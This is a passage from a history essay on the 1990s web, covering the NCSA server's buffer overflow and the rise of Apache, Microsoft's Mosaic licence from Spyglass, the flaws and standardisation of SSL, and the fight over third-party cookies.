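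The original alert proposed that site owners enlarge the reserved memory from 256 characters to 8,192 and rewrite the function that did the careless copying. In the revised alert (CERT Coordination Center, 1995), Beth Frank of NCSA advised against enlarging the memory. The program reserved space of that size in 154 places and copied itself in full for every connection. If all of that space were in use at once, each connection would take about 1.2 megabytes more memory. Some sites that had made the change were already reporting slower servers.

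NCSA thought that rewriting the one function should be enough, but on 24 February Lopatic warned Bugtraq that sites with only NCSA's patch were still vulnerable. There was at least one other dangerous overflow, in the code that turned a web address into a file name, and other subscribers had pointed to more. Lopatic's fix shortened each request as it arrived, before any of the unsafe functions could copy it. He posted it publicly so that many people would review it.

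NCSA still supported its users, and Frank's team had a patch ready within days. But a user had found the hole, users had noticed that the official patch was incomplete, and a user wrote the more thorough one. Not all of this can fairly be blamed on the departures, since Eric Bina had also released a faulty security fix for Mosaic in April 1994, when the original team was still at NCSA. When McCool left, the server lost the person who had collected everyone's corrections and put them into a single version.

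### The Apache Group

By the end of February eight site operators had taken over that job and called themselves the Apache Group. They started from version 1.3 of NCSA's server, added every published bug fix and worthwhile improvement they could find, and tested the result on their own sites. The first public release came in April 1995. NCSA happened to restart its own development around the same time, and Frank and her colleague Brandon Long joined the group's mailing list in March to share ideas and fixes. Robert Thau, one of the volunteers, then redesigned the server's internal structure, and Apache 1.0 was released on 1 December.

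Apache passed NCSA's server within a year of the group's formation. Netcraft's *Why do you need so many sites?*, which reports on a regular survey of web servers, put Apache on more than one in three sites in 1996, while NCSA's share had fallen from 57% to 18% in about a year. But the web was growing so fast that the number of sites running NCSA's software had risen from 10,835 to 62,430, and all of them needed someone to fix security holes. The Apache Software Foundation, which the group's members set up in 1999, writes of the "demise" of NCSA's server, which is too strong a word for 1996.

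The new group also had a stricter review rule than any at NCSA. As the project now describes it, a change to the code during a release cycle usually needs three votes in favour, and a single veto backed by a convincing technical reason can stop it. Under such a rule, Bina could not have sent out his faulty fix on his own. This safety norm came from people whose own sites would suffer if a fix was bad, rather than from the lab or the spin-out.

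Netscape, McCool's new employer, also competed in the web server market but did much less well there than with browsers. Its servers peaked at 17% of sites in March 1996 and lost to McCool's old code, which volunteers had taken over.

Free software has no sales to record, so its value hardly shows up in national accounts. In *Digital dark matter and the economic contribution of Apache*, Greenstein and Nagle (2014) estimated how much Apache was in use in the United States from a sample of more than 1% of the country's public-facing web servers, and valued it at the price of comparable commercial software. Their estimate was $2 billion to $12 billion, or 1.3% to 8.7% of the country's recorded investment in packaged software. They concluded that the return on the original federal spending had been very high.

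That method probably overstates the benefit, since some of the sites would not have paid for a commercial server if Apache had not existed. It also can't separate NCSA's contribution from that of the volunteers, who had replaced much of the server's design by the summer of 1995. Even so, the lower figure is large compared with the NSF's $3.73 million award for Mosaic. *Hidden Software and Veiled Value Creation*, a later study by Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, followed free server software over many years and found that economists also misjudge where companies' productivity comes from because of updates to that software.

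### Why users rescued the server but not the browser

The Apache project describes McCool's server as public-domain software, so anyone could change it, pass it on or build a product from it. Mosaic belonged to the university, and NCSA gave out its Macintosh and Windows source code only on a signed request.

But this doesn't explain why no group like Apache formed around the Unix version of Mosaic, whose code users could also modify and share. The difference lay partly in the users. Server operators were often programmers, they had working sites to protect, and they had already built their own additions on NCSA's code, so switching to other server software would have been a nuisance. Most people who used a browser could not have repaired it and had no reason to try, since they could quickly download Netscape, which was faster, for free.

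When maintainers leave a public system, the people who still depend on it have to repair it, which only helps if they have the skill and the legal right to do so. The lab can also continue the work itself, as NCSA did with Frank and Long, and as the nonprofit AI lab Ai2 did after losing staff of its own. NCSA's remaining Mosaic staff had to compete with their former colleagues and later with Microsoft.

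### From Spyglass to Internet Explorer

Microsoft's licence from Spyglass took effect on 9 December 1994, according to Microsoft and Spyglass' *Amendment #2 to Technology Cooperation Agreement, Including Amendment of OEM/Source License Agreement* (1997). That was twelve days before the university settled with Netscape. Microsoft paid $2 million that month to buy some of Spyglass's basic browser code outright, a Spyglass spokeswoman said in The Seattle Times' *Spyglass Blames Loss On Microsoft* (1997). For Windows 95 it owed a flat fee, with no royalty on each copy. Jim Clark had complained that Microsoft got the single payment he was refused, which was true for the most important version of Internet Explorer.

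How much of the students' work ended up in Explorer is less certain. Wikipedia's *Mosaic (web browser)* reports that Spyglass licensed the technology and trademarks but never used NCSA's source code. The contract covers "Spyglass' and NCSA's Mosaic browser software", and Explorer carried a notice that it was based on NCSA Mosaic, but neither proves that Microsoft shipped any of the original code. Microsoft certainly got the right to use Mosaic, so it did not face the kind of legal threat that had frightened off some of Netscape's customers.

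In December 1995 Microsoft licensed more code so that it could offer Explorer on other systems, and this time it agreed to pay for each user. Because Microsoft was giving the browser away, each copy for the Macintosh or the older Windows 3.1 would add to what it owed. *Microsoft's $8 Million Goodbye to Spyglass* (Elstrom, 1997) reports that the royalties were capped at $5 million a year. On 2 January 1997 Spyglass announced a quarterly loss. It said that it had received only the minimum quarterly payment of $400,000 and no report of how many copies Microsoft had distributed, and that it would audit Microsoft's figures. A Microsoft spokesman replied that the company had prepaid several million dollars and was probably ahead on its payments.

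The audit never happened. On 21 January the two companies agreed that Microsoft would pay $7.5 million in cash and provide up to $500,000 of software in exchange for a permanent licence with no more royalties. Including earlier payments and one last minimum payment, Microsoft paid $10.6 million in cash for the licence. At the 50 cents a copy that Clark remembered, that would have covered about 21 million copies. Tech Monitor thought the price "very much like small change" for the core technology of Explorer, though it noted that Spyglass needed the money and had already planned for Microsoft's royalties to dwindle. Spyglass was turning to browsers for televisions, pagers and other devices.

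NCSA made far less money from Mosaic, its most successful program, than the companies that came after it did. Tech Monitor estimated that Spyglass passed about 7% of its income to NCSA. If that rate applied to everything Microsoft paid Spyglass, NCSA's share would have been around $740,000, about a fifth of the NSF's award for Mosaic.

### The case that the public did well

The NSF had not funded NCSA to make a profit or to run the world's browser, so money for the university is a poor test of whether the public funding worked. On this view, displacement, the movement of users from the lab's system to the one its former staff built, was a sign that it had. Netscape's browser was faster and more reliable than Mosaic, according to the Computer History Museum, and free to individuals, while website owners got Apache. In December 1993 the *New York Times* reported that Mosaic's admirers thought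 it could create an entire industry, and within two years it had. NCSA still quotes the passage in its own history.

Much of this is persuasive. If NCSA had kept its programmers and its users, people would probably have had a slower browser for longer, and a centre meant for scientists would have spent its time answering support emails. The assumption that the departures were necessary is weaker. Spyglass and other licensees were already selling versions of Mosaic, and Apache succeeded without the original author or a company behind it. A good commercial browser might have come from someone else, though probably not as quickly.

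It also leaves out who controlled how browsers behaved. While most people used Mosaic, a few students in Illinois could refuse to build in a feature for tracking users, as Aleks Totic said they had. After January 1997 NCSA had no new browser in which it could make such a choice. Explorer overtook Netscape by 1998, partly because it came free with Windows, and Microsoft and Netscape mostly decided what browsers would reveal about their users by default.

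## Security in the new browser, 1994 to 1999

Scientists who used Mosaic in 1993 mostly read documents that were open to everyone, so an eavesdropper gained little by watching them. Netscape wanted to sell software to companies that took orders over the web. A shopper had to type a card number into a form, which HTTP sent as plain text, and could not check that the site asking for the number belonged to the shop. Unlike research browsing, online shopping needed encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it.

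In April 1994, Jay Tenenbaum, chief executive of Enterprise Integration Technologies (EIT), said, "There is currently no commercially safe way to consummate a sale." Vaccinia (1994), in *Secure HTTP/Mosaic*, forwarded his press release to cypherpunks, a mailing list for people who wanted everyone to have strong encryption.

### The plan for a secure Mosaic

In the release, EIT, which Marc Andreessen had joined after leaving Illinois, announced a plan with NCSA and RSA Data Security to add security code to Mosaic and to NCSA's web server. RSA sold the best-known form of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the public key but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt it. NCSA would leave the security code to EIT, then give the software away and license it to companies.

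EIT's protocol, Secure HTTP (S-HTTP), protected each message separately. A page's author could specify how the browser should send a reply, and the browser and server negotiated whether to sign it, encrypt it or both, and with which algorithms. Buyers did not need their own keys, but anyone who had one could use it to sign a contract. The prototype marked a signed document with a red seal on a yellow sheet of paper, and showed the paper folded into an envelope if the document was encrypted.

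EIT planned to send the protocol to RSA, NCSA and a third organisation for outside review at the end of April, revise it, and submit it as an experimental internet standard by late May. Members of CommerceNet, a trial of online trade that EIT managed, would get the software in September, and the public soon afterwards. In June RSA and EIT moved the work into a joint company, Terisa Systems. Allen (1994) forwarded the company's announcement to the web's developers in *RSA and EIT Joint Venture*. Terisa promised to deliver its code to NCSA in September and planned to sell toolkits to other companies in the fourth quarter. Spry, one of those companies, expected to have S-HTTP in its browsers early in 1995.

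By then Netscape had shipped a rival protocol, the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), in Navigator 1.0 and a $5,000 web server for merchants, both released on 15 December 1994. "The Internet is now open for business," Andreessen said in the press release. Netscape (1994) had announced the products in September.

SSL encrypted the whole connection underneath HTTP, so merchants barely had to change their pages. *TLS*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, rates this approach as architecturally the worst available, with the single advantage that it was doable. Netscape controlled both the browser and the server, so it did not need deals with banks or operating system makers. S-HTTP needed page authors, browser makers and server makers to adopt it together, and NCSA was losing its users that winter.

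S-HTTP could do things that SSL could not, such as attach a lasting signature to a document. Phillip Hallam-Baker, a web security specialist at MIT, complained in 1996 that a company could not inspect SSL traffic at its firewall or keep spare copies of the keys. Shops could sell things without any of these features, but they needed customers whose browsers supported the same protocol, and by mid-1995 most customers used Netscape's browser.

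### How SSL set up a private connection

Kipp Hickman, a Netscape engineer, designed the protocol and wrote the code in three months, according to Ristić (2025), in *The Legend of Kipp Hickman*. A connection worked roughly like this:

1. The browser sent the server a random number, called the challenge, and a list of the encryption methods it could use.
2. The server replied with its certificate, a statement signed by a trusted authority that a particular public key belonged to a particular site. The browser checked the signature.
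3. The browser made up a random secret, encrypted it with the server's public key and sent it. Only the server, which held the private key, could read it.
4. Both ends calculated session keys from the secret. They used these keys for one session and then discarded them.
5. Each end proved that it had the keys, and they then exchanged web pages and forms in encrypted form. A message authentication code (MAC), a kind of checksum that depends on a secret key, let the receiver detect any changes.

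Setting up a session took five to eight messages, according to *An Overview of SSL (version 2)*. Hickman's specification required the server to prove its identity every time but made this optional for the user. EIT had made the same choice for S-HTTP because there were far fewer servers than browsers, so servers needed far fewer certificates.

### What was wrong with versions 1 and 2

Netscape never released version 1 of SSL. In a 2011 passage quoted by the security company Exabeam, Hallam-Baker wrote that he and Allan Schiffman "broke it in ten minutes" when Andreessen presented it at a meeting at MIT. Schiffman was EIT's chief technical officer and had demonstrated the secure Mosaic, so he was a competitor as well as an expert. The story dates back to at least August 1996, when Peter Gutmann (1996), in *SSL*, asked the cypherpunks whether two people really had broken the protocol before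 the speaker sat down. He was writing a paper on SSL and could find almost nothing about its origins that was more than a year old.

Hallam-Baker wrote the following month that the first design had ignored attackers who change messages rather than only read them. Hickman gave a similar account to the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike, saying that the team was mostly trying to stop passive eavesdropping. When they heard about the man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone sits between browser and server and impersonates each to the other, he said they "just threw that in at the end".

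Version 2 of SSL was the first to reach users. O'Reilly's *The SSL/TLS Protocol* places it in Navigator 1 and 2, while Ristić dates it to Navigator 1.1 in March 1995, although Netscape was already selling SSL in December 1994. The most serious flaw that Wagner and Schneier describe in *Analysis of the SSL 3.0 protocol* was that the browser began by sending its list of encryption methods unprotected, so an attacker on the line could delete the strong ones. The browser and server would then settle on weak encryption, each believing that the other supported nothing stronger.

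The export version shortened the MAC key to 40 bits along with the encryption key, although the law did not require a shorter MAC key. Version 2 also left the length of the padding (filler at the end of a message) unprotected, so an attacker might cut real data off the end. The browser also did not check that the certificate belonged to the site the user had asked for. Simon Spero demonstrated this with a proxy, a server that relays traffic. A user could ask for one site and get Netscape's home page, with the key icon for a secure connection still showing.

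Netscape published version 3 of SSL in 1996. At the end of the set-up, each side now sent a MAC covering all the earlier messages, so the two ends could detect an altered list of ciphers and stop. MAC keys had at least 128 bits even in the export version, and the MAC used a better-studied formula. Wagner and Schneier still found small flaws but judged the new version a valuable contribution. In *Finite-State Analysis of SSL 3.0*, Mitchell, Shmatikov and Stern (1998) started with a simplified protocol, had a program search it for attacks, and corrected each error the program found. They rediscovered the main weaknesses of version 2 this way, so a systematic check could have found them without unusual insight.

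### Searching a 40-bit key

The best-known weakness of Netscape's encryption was deliberate. American law restricted the export of strong encryption, so Netscape made a domestic browser with 128-bit secret keys and a weaker international one. The international browser also used 128-bit keys, but it sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, leaving only 40 secret. Gutmann traced the limit to an agreement between the Software Publishers Association and the US government, which gave special export status to RC4, the cipher Netscape used. The limit affected Americans too, because nearly all the browsers in use were the free international version, according to Goldberg and Wagner's *Randomness and the Netscape Browser*.

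In mid-July 1995 Hal Finney, a cypherpunk, recorded an encrypted order to Netscape from an invented customer, Mr Cosmic Kumquat, and challenged others to read it. Damien Doligez, a researcher at INRIA, the French computer science institute, announced on 15 August that he had decrypted it. *SSL message broken* (That Whispering Wolf, 1995) is a copy of his announcement forwarded to Bugtraq, a security mailing list.

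A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. Doligez ran a program on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three French institutions, where many users were on holiday. Together the machines tried about 850,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take about 15 days, and on average the right key turns up halfway through. Doligez found it after 8 days, having tried a little over half. At the same speed, trying every 128-bit key would take more than 10^25 years.

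David Byers and Eric Young, working with Adam Back, had found the key about two hours before him. Finney set a second challenge, and about 200 people solved it together in 31.8 hours, according to Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*. By January 1997 Ian Goldberg could find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours on Berkeley's computers.

Netscape replied that someone had decrypted one message, and that at an estimated cost of at least $10,000 a message, the method was pointless for stealing a single card number. It still considered 40 bits enough for consumer card payments, but told customers to use 128 bits where they could and asked them to help lobby against the export controls. In early 1996 a student, Andrew Twyman, decrypted a message for $584, according to *More about last Netscape SSL cracking*. Netscape had a fair point about the law, which it could not change, but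 its argument about cost could hold only for a while because computers kept getting cheaper.

### A predictable random number

On 17 September 1995 Goldberg and David Wagner, both PhD students at Berkeley, announced a flaw that also affected the 128-bit browser. SSL depends on a secret that nobody can guess. Computers can't produce true randomness by calculation, so programs generate such secrets by repeatedly scrambling a starting number called a seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the scrambling method can reproduce the secrets.

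Netscape would not say how it made its seed, so the students reverse-engineered the program by hand. The Unix browser combined the time of day, in seconds and microseconds, with the process numbers that the operating system had assigned to the browser and to the program that launched it. The Windows and Macintosh versions used similar inputs.

An attacker who could see the network traffic knew the time to within a second. If he also had an account on the computer running the browser, he could list the process numbers with an ordinary command. That left only the microseconds, which had a million possible values. For each one, the attacker calculated the challenge that the browser would have sent and compared it with the real one, which had crossed the network unencrypted. When the two matched, the same seed gave him the secret key. The whole search took 25 seconds on a Hewlett-Packard workstation.

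An attacker without an account also had to guess the process numbers of the browser and its parent. Each had 15 bits, but Netscape added them so that they overlapped, and together they contributed only 27. With about 20 bits for the microseconds, the total was at most 47 bits, compared with the 128 that Netscape advertised. The process numbers were also easy to narrow down. The parent's was often 1, and an attacker could estimate the browser's by emailing a non-existent user on that computer, because the bounced message often contained a recent process number.

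| What the attacker knows, besides the time to the second | Seeds to try | Time at 40,000 seeds a second |
|---|---|---|
| Both process numbers | 1 million | 25 seconds |
| Parent is 1, browser's number to within 100 values | 100 million | about 42 minutes |
| Parent is 1 | 33 billion | about 9.5 days |
| Neither number | up to 141 trillion (2^47) | about 111 years |

Only the first of these times was measured. The others are calculated from the same speed, and a network of computers would cut them sharply. Goldberg and Wagner thought even a remote attacker could finish in minutes. The export limit could not explain this flaw, since both versions of the browser used the same seed.

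### Patches, reviewers and a bounty

Netscape had already warned investors in its June 1995 prospectus that its security might fail. It said that critical issues in the commercial use of the internet, including security, "remain unresolved and may impact the growth of Internet use", and that even with SSL, intruders might break in and expose information on its customers' computers. Its contracts limited what it would owe customers after a failure, but it could not promise that courts would uphold those limits, and it said it "currently does not have product liability insurance to protect against these risks." NCSA had also refused responsibility for damage, but it had given Mosaic away, while Netscape was charging $5,000 for a server whose main attraction was its security.

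Netscape responded quickly to the Berkeley students. It promised test versions of a fix within two days in a press release of 25 September, which Jeff Weinstein posted to the cypherpunks mailing list (*Security Update news release*, 1995). The new seed used many times more random information than the old one. Taher Elgamal, Netscape's chief scientist, had posted a list of proposed sources for it, including the position of the mouse, the last key pressed and part of the contents of the screen. Netscape put the source code for the new seed on the internet and hired outside experts to review it. The update also dealt with possible stack overflows, the same kind of flaw that had left NCSA's server open to intruders in February.

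Goldberg and Wagner welcomed the patch but noted that Netscape had published only that one piece of its security code. They also reported that Netscape had declined an offer from Jim Bidzos, the president of RSA, to review the security before the first release. Bidzos said Netscape was asking RSA to review it this time.

On 10 October Netscape announced a "Bugs Bounty" for test versions of Navigator 2.0. Its terms survive in a parody by a writer using the name Alice de 'nonymous (1995), *Bugs Bounty*. The first person to report a severe security bug would get $1,000. Anyone who found a lesser security bug could choose an item from Netscape's shop, and people who found severe bugs of other kinds would enter a draw for 50 mugs and 50 polo shirts. In *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*, the company's spokeswoman told the Associated Press that it made sense to "harness the intelligence of all the people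 out there".

Community ConneXion, a small internet provider in Berkeley, had offered a reward for flaws in software advertised as secure before Netscape started its own programme. *Community ConneXion Offers Reward for Exposing Encryption Flaws* (sameer, 1995) announced the offer on 19 September. Alice pointed out that $1,000 was worth about 16.5 Netscape shares and that Netscape alone would decide which bugs were severe. Netscape's programme also ended when the final version shipped, so it paid nothing for flaws in the browser that most people would use. Still, Netscape was offering money for bug reports, which NCSA had relied on Mosaic's users to provide for free.

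### Were secrecy and speed to blame?

Goldberg and Wagner blamed secrecy for the flawed seed. They argued that small mistakes in security code are easy to make and that only outside experts reading the source will catch them. The timing supports their argument, because the browser had been on sale for months before the two students found the problem, and they had to take the program apart to do it, which is much harder than reading its source. Hallam-Baker gave another cause. He said Netscape had RSA's toolkit, which included a test for poor random numbers, but Hickman had disconnected the test. If so, a careful colleague could have found the flaw without the source being published. Hallam-Baker was a persistent critic of Netscape, and nobody else confirms his account.

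Publishing code or a specification doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. The source code of NCSA's server was public, but its buffer overflow went unnoticed until a stranger used it to break in. Publication does make it easier for people who want to look. Wagner, Schneier and others found a series of errors in SSL's published specification.

Speed explains the gaps in SSL versions 1 and 2 better than secrecy does. Hickman had three months, and he added the protection against impostors last. Ristić defends him, arguing that he had one chance and limited resources and chose a project he could finish. The history of S-HTTP partly supports this defense. EIT planned its reviews first and produced a more ambitious design, but few shoppers ever used it. Netscape's hurry gave users weak protection in 1994 instead of better protection later. If Netscape had accepted RSA's offer, it could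 probably have had the seed checked without much delay. The 40-bit keys were a result of export law, not of speed or secrecy.

### From SSL to TLS

Netscape had started to bring in a standards body before any of these attacks. In July 1995, Elgamal chaired a session on a proposed SSL working group at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards (Fernandez, 1995, *Secure Socket Layer BOF (SSL)*). Netscape had a good reason to share control, because Microsoft had designed a competing protocol, PCT, which fixed many of the holes in SSL version 2. Hallam-Baker thought Microsoft wanted to stop Netscape from changing SSL as it pleased and shutting Microsoft out. According to O'Reilly, others in the industry were annoyed and accused Microsoft of having no interest in working with standards bodies.

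The dispute was partly about who could decide on the next version. *Internet TAO*, a study of the economics of the standard, explains that an agreement to make all changes through one process protects companies and users from sudden incompatibility. The agreement also stops any one of them from innovating alone and gives whoever owns the standard a valuable advantage, which Netscape would have had if it had kept SSL.

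Netscape and Microsoft eventually agreed to support an IETF standard developed in the open. In May 1996 Tom Weinstein (1996), a Netscape engineer, told Tom Stephens of Microsoft on the working group's mailing list that he agreed with the name Transport Layer Security (TLS). The new name and some changes to the protocol helped the IETF avoid seeming to rubber-stamp Netscape's work. Netscape's last published version of SSL 3.0 is dated 18 November 1996, according to the IETF.

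Dierks and Allen (1997) wrote the drafts of *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0*. Both worked at Consensus Development, a small San Francisco company, and Christopher Allen had told the web's developers about Terisa in 1994. TLS 1.0 was very close to SSL 3.0. O'Reilly's *TLS Standards Activities* lists a different formula for detecting changes to data and a slightly different set of ciphers. The IETF published TLS 1.0 in 1999, and from then on no single company could decide what counted as a secure connection on the web.

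### Did commerce create the norm?

There is a strong case that commerce brought encryption to web browsers. Mosaic went without it for over a year, and the first plan to add it was announced at the launch of an online trade trial. Netscape then made encryption standard in the most popular browser because merchants would pay for it. Federal agencies had also pressed NCSA for encryption, but they had too few users to make every browser maker add it.

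Commercial priorities also kept the level of protection low. Netscape defended 40-bit keys by comparing the cost of breaking a message with the value of a card number. That test is reasonable for a shop, which can absorb some fraud, but poor for someone whose messages could put them in danger. Doligez rejected it even for shopping, advising readers, "Don't trust your credit card number to this protocol."

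The habit of letting outsiders examine security code came from cryptographers, who had held to it for years. Netscape adopted it in part after two students publicly embarrassed the company. Netscape's protection of payments did not extend to privacy in general. In the same browser, the company introduced cookies, which let sites recognise returning visitors. SSL hid a shopper's card number from eavesdroppers, but the site could still record everything the shopper did there, and most web traffic in 1995 had no encryption.

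## Cookies, page tags and who set the web's rules, 1993 to 2026

Netscape handed SSL over to the IETF, but most of the features it added to its browser reached users before any standards body had agreed to them. Marc Andreessen had already worked this way at NCSA, before he co-founded Netscape.

### The image tag

In early 1993 HTML had about 18 tags, according to The History of the Web's *The Origin of the IMG Tag*. Readers had to click a link to see a picture, which opened in a separate window. On 25 February, Andreessen (1993) proposed a tag called IMG to the www-talk mailing list in *proposed new tag*. An author would put an image file's address in the tag, and the browser would fetch the file and show it in the text. Andreessen asked for better ideas, but said that Mosaic needed the feature, that he had it working and that NCSA would at least use it internally.

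Tim Berners-Lee replied the next day that he would rather not change HTML until it was on its way to becoming an internet standard. He had imagined using an ordinary link with a note asking the browser to show its target in the page, and a browser that didn't understand the note would still show the link. The one drawback he saw was that a clickable picture would need one link inside another. Tony Johnson, of the physics laboratory SLAC in California, had almost the same feature in his own browser, Midas, under different names, and expected to release it any week. This supported Andreessen's argument to Berners-Lee that day that "some browsers are going to be implementing this feature somehow", so they had better all do it the same way.

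In March Berners-Lee proposed a more general tag, INCLUDE or EMBED, that could bring in any kind of document. On 12 March Andreessen turned this down because he thought it raised difficult problems that had little to do with pictures. He asked, for example, what a browser should do if two documents embedded each other. He was close to releasing a version of Mosaic with pictures, and said NCSA would probably use IMG.

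It did, and web pages still use the tag. O'Reilly's *A Long Digression into How Standards Are Made* goes back through the 15-day discussion to find out why HTML has this tag and not one of the others. Andreessen's objection to EMBED was reasonable, but he also had a working browser that thousands of people were about to download.

The address in the tag could point to any server, and the browser fetched the picture without asking the reader. This side effect mattered later, but in 1993 the risk was small because a server had no reliable way of recognising the same reader twice.

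### Netscape's tags and the W3C

The same habit helped Netscape commercially. The first Navigator supported tags that were in no agreed version of HTML, including CENTER, which centred text, FONT, which changed its size, and BLINK, which made it flash. Later versions added frames, which divided the window into separate pages. Page authors liked these effects, but their pages could look wrong in Mosaic, so many added a notice that the page was "best viewed with Netscape" and a link for downloading it, which gave Netscape free advertising. Individuals could get the browser for nothing, so it was easier for readers to switch browsers than to complain about a page.

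Some websites checked which browser was requesting a page and sent the fancier version only to Netscape's, which identified itself by its code name, Mozilla. Microsoft therefore made Internet Explorer identify itself as Mozilla too. David Kristol's history of the cookie standard, *HTTP Cookies* (2001), prints a typical request from Internet Explorer 5.5, in which the browser's description still begins with "Mozilla/4.0".

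Berners-Lee founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) at MIT in October 1994 so that browser makers and other companies could agree on common formats. He feared that competition between them would split the web into incompatible versions. Netscape's tags soon became a good example of this problem, but they didn't prompt the W3C's founding, as popular histories sometimes suggest. The W3C opened at the start of October, and Netscape's first public test version came out on the 13th.

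The W3C could only recommend standards, and its members, the same companies that were adding the tags, could ignore them. In January 1997 it published HTML 3.2, which largely described what browsers already did and included CENTER and FONT. At the end of that year, in HTML 4.0, it advised authors to stop using both tags, but browsers kept displaying them because so many pages contained them. Shipping first did not secure a place for BLINK, which readers could see and found annoying. It never got into a W3C standard, and Firefox, a descendant of Netscape's browser, dropped it in 2013.

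### How a cookie links two visits

Readers could not see cookies. HTTP treats every request as new, so an early web shop could not keep track of what a customer had put in the basket. Shops could store the information in the page or its address, but then the customer could edit it, or lose part of the basket by pressing the Back button. One of Netscape's customers asked for a better method, and Lou Montulli designed cookies in 1994.

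A cookie is a short piece of text that a server sends with a page. The browser stores it and returns it with each later request to the same server. The server gets back only what it sent, so a cookie can't search the user's disk, though early press reports suggested it could. Usually the text is an identifying number that means nothing to anyone else.

Montulli had privacy in mind. Some of the web's developers wanted every browser to have a permanent number that all sites could read, and he opposed this. With cookies, a newspaper and a shop each give the reader a different number, and neither can read the other's. But an advertiser with pictures on both sites can get around this protection. Suppose that a news site and a health site both carry advertisements from a company called ads.example:

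1. On Monday a reader opens an article about an election on the news site. The page contains an image tag pointing to ads.example, so the browser requests the picture from there.
2. The advertiser's server sends the picture with a cookie containing the number 7301, and the browser stores it.
3. On Tuesday the reader opens a page about insomnia on the health site, which also has a picture from ads.example. The browser requests the picture and returns the number 7301. It also sends the address of the page the picture is on, as browsers normally do.
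4. The advertiser now knows that the person who read about the election also read about insomnia.

This is a third-party cookie, because it comes from neither the reader nor the site the reader chose to visit. Each site knows about one visit, but the advertiser knows about both, and about visits to any other site that carries its pictures. The advertiser does not yet know who 7301 is, but if the reader later gives a name and address to a site that shares them with it, it can attach them to the whole record.

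If the browser refuses cookies from ads.example, the reader still sees both advertisements, but the advertiser has to guess whether the two requests came from the same person. It could compare their internet addresses, but in the 1990s these were unreliable because everyone on a company's shared connection could have the same address, and a home user could get a new one each time they dialed in.

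Netscape's first public test version accepted every cookie, including those from third parties, without telling the user. According to History of Information's *Louis Montulli II Invents the HTTP Cookie*, Netscape first used cookies to check whether visitors to its own website had been there before. Most people learned of them only from an article in the *Financial Times* on 12 February 1996, 16 months after the release. Some users then looked at the browser's cookie file, found the names of sites they had never knowingly visited, and feared that somebody had broken into their computers.

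### The IETF tries to change the default

The web's developers began discussing cookies in public in April 1995, half a year after Netscape started shipping them. Brian Behlendorf, who was helping to start Apache, wanted site owners to be able to follow a visitor from page to page. He suggested that the browser choose its own number and discard it when the user quit. Kristol, an engineer at Bell Labs, proposed a simpler cookie that the browser would return only to the server that had set it. Montulli proposed Netscape's version, which let a company share a cookie among several of its servers.

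In December the IETF's working group on HTTP asked the three camps to settle on one design. Kristol led a sub-group that grew to eight people, including Montulli. Kristol's design seemed to have some support in the working group, and the sub-group also found a new, simpler design attractive. But browsers and servers already used Netscape's cookies, and the members soon decided that any replacement would have to work with them. They chose Netscape's design and began tightening its rules.

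This was before advertisers had much at stake. DoubleClick, which became the best-known advertising network of the 1990s, incorporated in January 1996, and the sub-group first discussed the company that June. Koen Holtman, a Dutch member, had independently worked out that third-party cookies could be used to build profiles, and he persuaded the others that Europeans would object. An October 1995 European Union directive required people's informed consent before anyone collected such data.

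The sub-group wrote a rule against it in February 1996. The final text, *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997), called a request "unverifiable" if the user had no chance to see where it would go before the browser sent it. Pictures that load automatically are the usual case. For these requests, a browser had to refuse cookies from an unrelated site, though its makers could offer a setting, off by default, that lifted the restriction. In the example, the reader would have had to choose to let ads.example set its cookie.

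The IETF published the text in February 1997 as RFC 2109, part of its numbered "request for comments" series. Kristol's group had essentially finished it within seven months, but publication took another seven, partly because the IETF's steering group wanted stricter wording on privacy. By then Internet Explorer had 20% to 30% of users, and advertising networks had built their businesses on cookies that the new standard required browsers to refuse.

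### The argument with the advertisers

In March 1997 Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick asked the working group to change the rule. Hedlund (1997), who had taken notes for the sub-group, quoted his objection that "99% of the population will see no reason to change the default". Merriman argued that refusing third-party cookies by default was in practice the same as banning them. He wanted the IETF to explain the risk and leave the choice to browser makers.

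Marc Hedlund replied that the sub-group had intended to prevent this kind of tracking unless the user deliberately allowed it. He said people expected what they told one site to stay there, so if someone gave a postcode to one site and an age to another, neither site should end up with both. He called it "deplorable" to ask for a change to an agreed standard for commercial gain.

The two sides agreed about how defaults work but disagreed about whose interests should decide them. Advertisers said that targeted advertising paid for free websites, that their profiles were anonymous and that asking permission each time would be too much trouble. Yaron Goland of Microsoft added that small sites might close without the income, leaving the web less varied. He also thought the IETF should not specify what a browser's controls do. Defenders of the rule answered that networks could still show advertisements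 and would lose only the ability to choose them by tracking people. The working group's chairman stopped the discussion after 69 messages in seven days.

The previous June, Benjamin Franz had raised a more awkward objection in a debate about letting a site share its cookies with others. He argued that if the standard offered no open way to share them, sites would find hidden ways that were harder to detect, and users would have a false sense of security. He had a point, since websites can share data about a visitor without cookies. But hidden methods take more work than cookies, which take almost none when the browser accepts them automatically.

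Later events supported the critics of tracking. In January 2000 DoubleClick's merger with Abacus Direct, a marketing database company, led to a federal investigation. The company had compiled profiles of 100,000 people without their knowledge and intended to sell them, according to a Privacy Foundation report that Kristol quotes. Merriman was right about defaults, though. A 2001 study that Kristol cites found that users had rejected fewer than 1% of cookies in more than a billion page views. Some of those users may have known about cookies and not minded them, but others had probably never heard of the setting.

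### Why the browser makers ignored the rule

Neither Netscape nor Microsoft adopted the default, and Kristol thought the reason was money. Both companies gave browsers away and sold server software, so their paying customers were website operators, who wanted advertising. With SSL, by contrast, merchants had wanted the protection as much as shoppers did.

The companies also had a technical complaint. RFC 2109 allowed a server to attach new pieces of information to a cookie, and the two browsers handled unfamiliar pieces differently. Navigator took the first piece as the cookie's name and value, while Explorer took the last, so a site that followed the standard could get the wrong cookie back from Explorer. This was a good reason to delay adopting the new format, but browsers could refuse third-party cookies without it. Netscape added a setting to do so but left it off by default.

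Accounts of Montulli's role in this differ. Digital Content Next, a trade association for online publishers, reports that Netscape and Microsoft kept third-party cookies despite his protests, but Montulli has written that he alone made the decision for Netscape in 1996. His account is the better evidence for what he decided. Either way, he co-wrote a standard that his employer then declined to follow.

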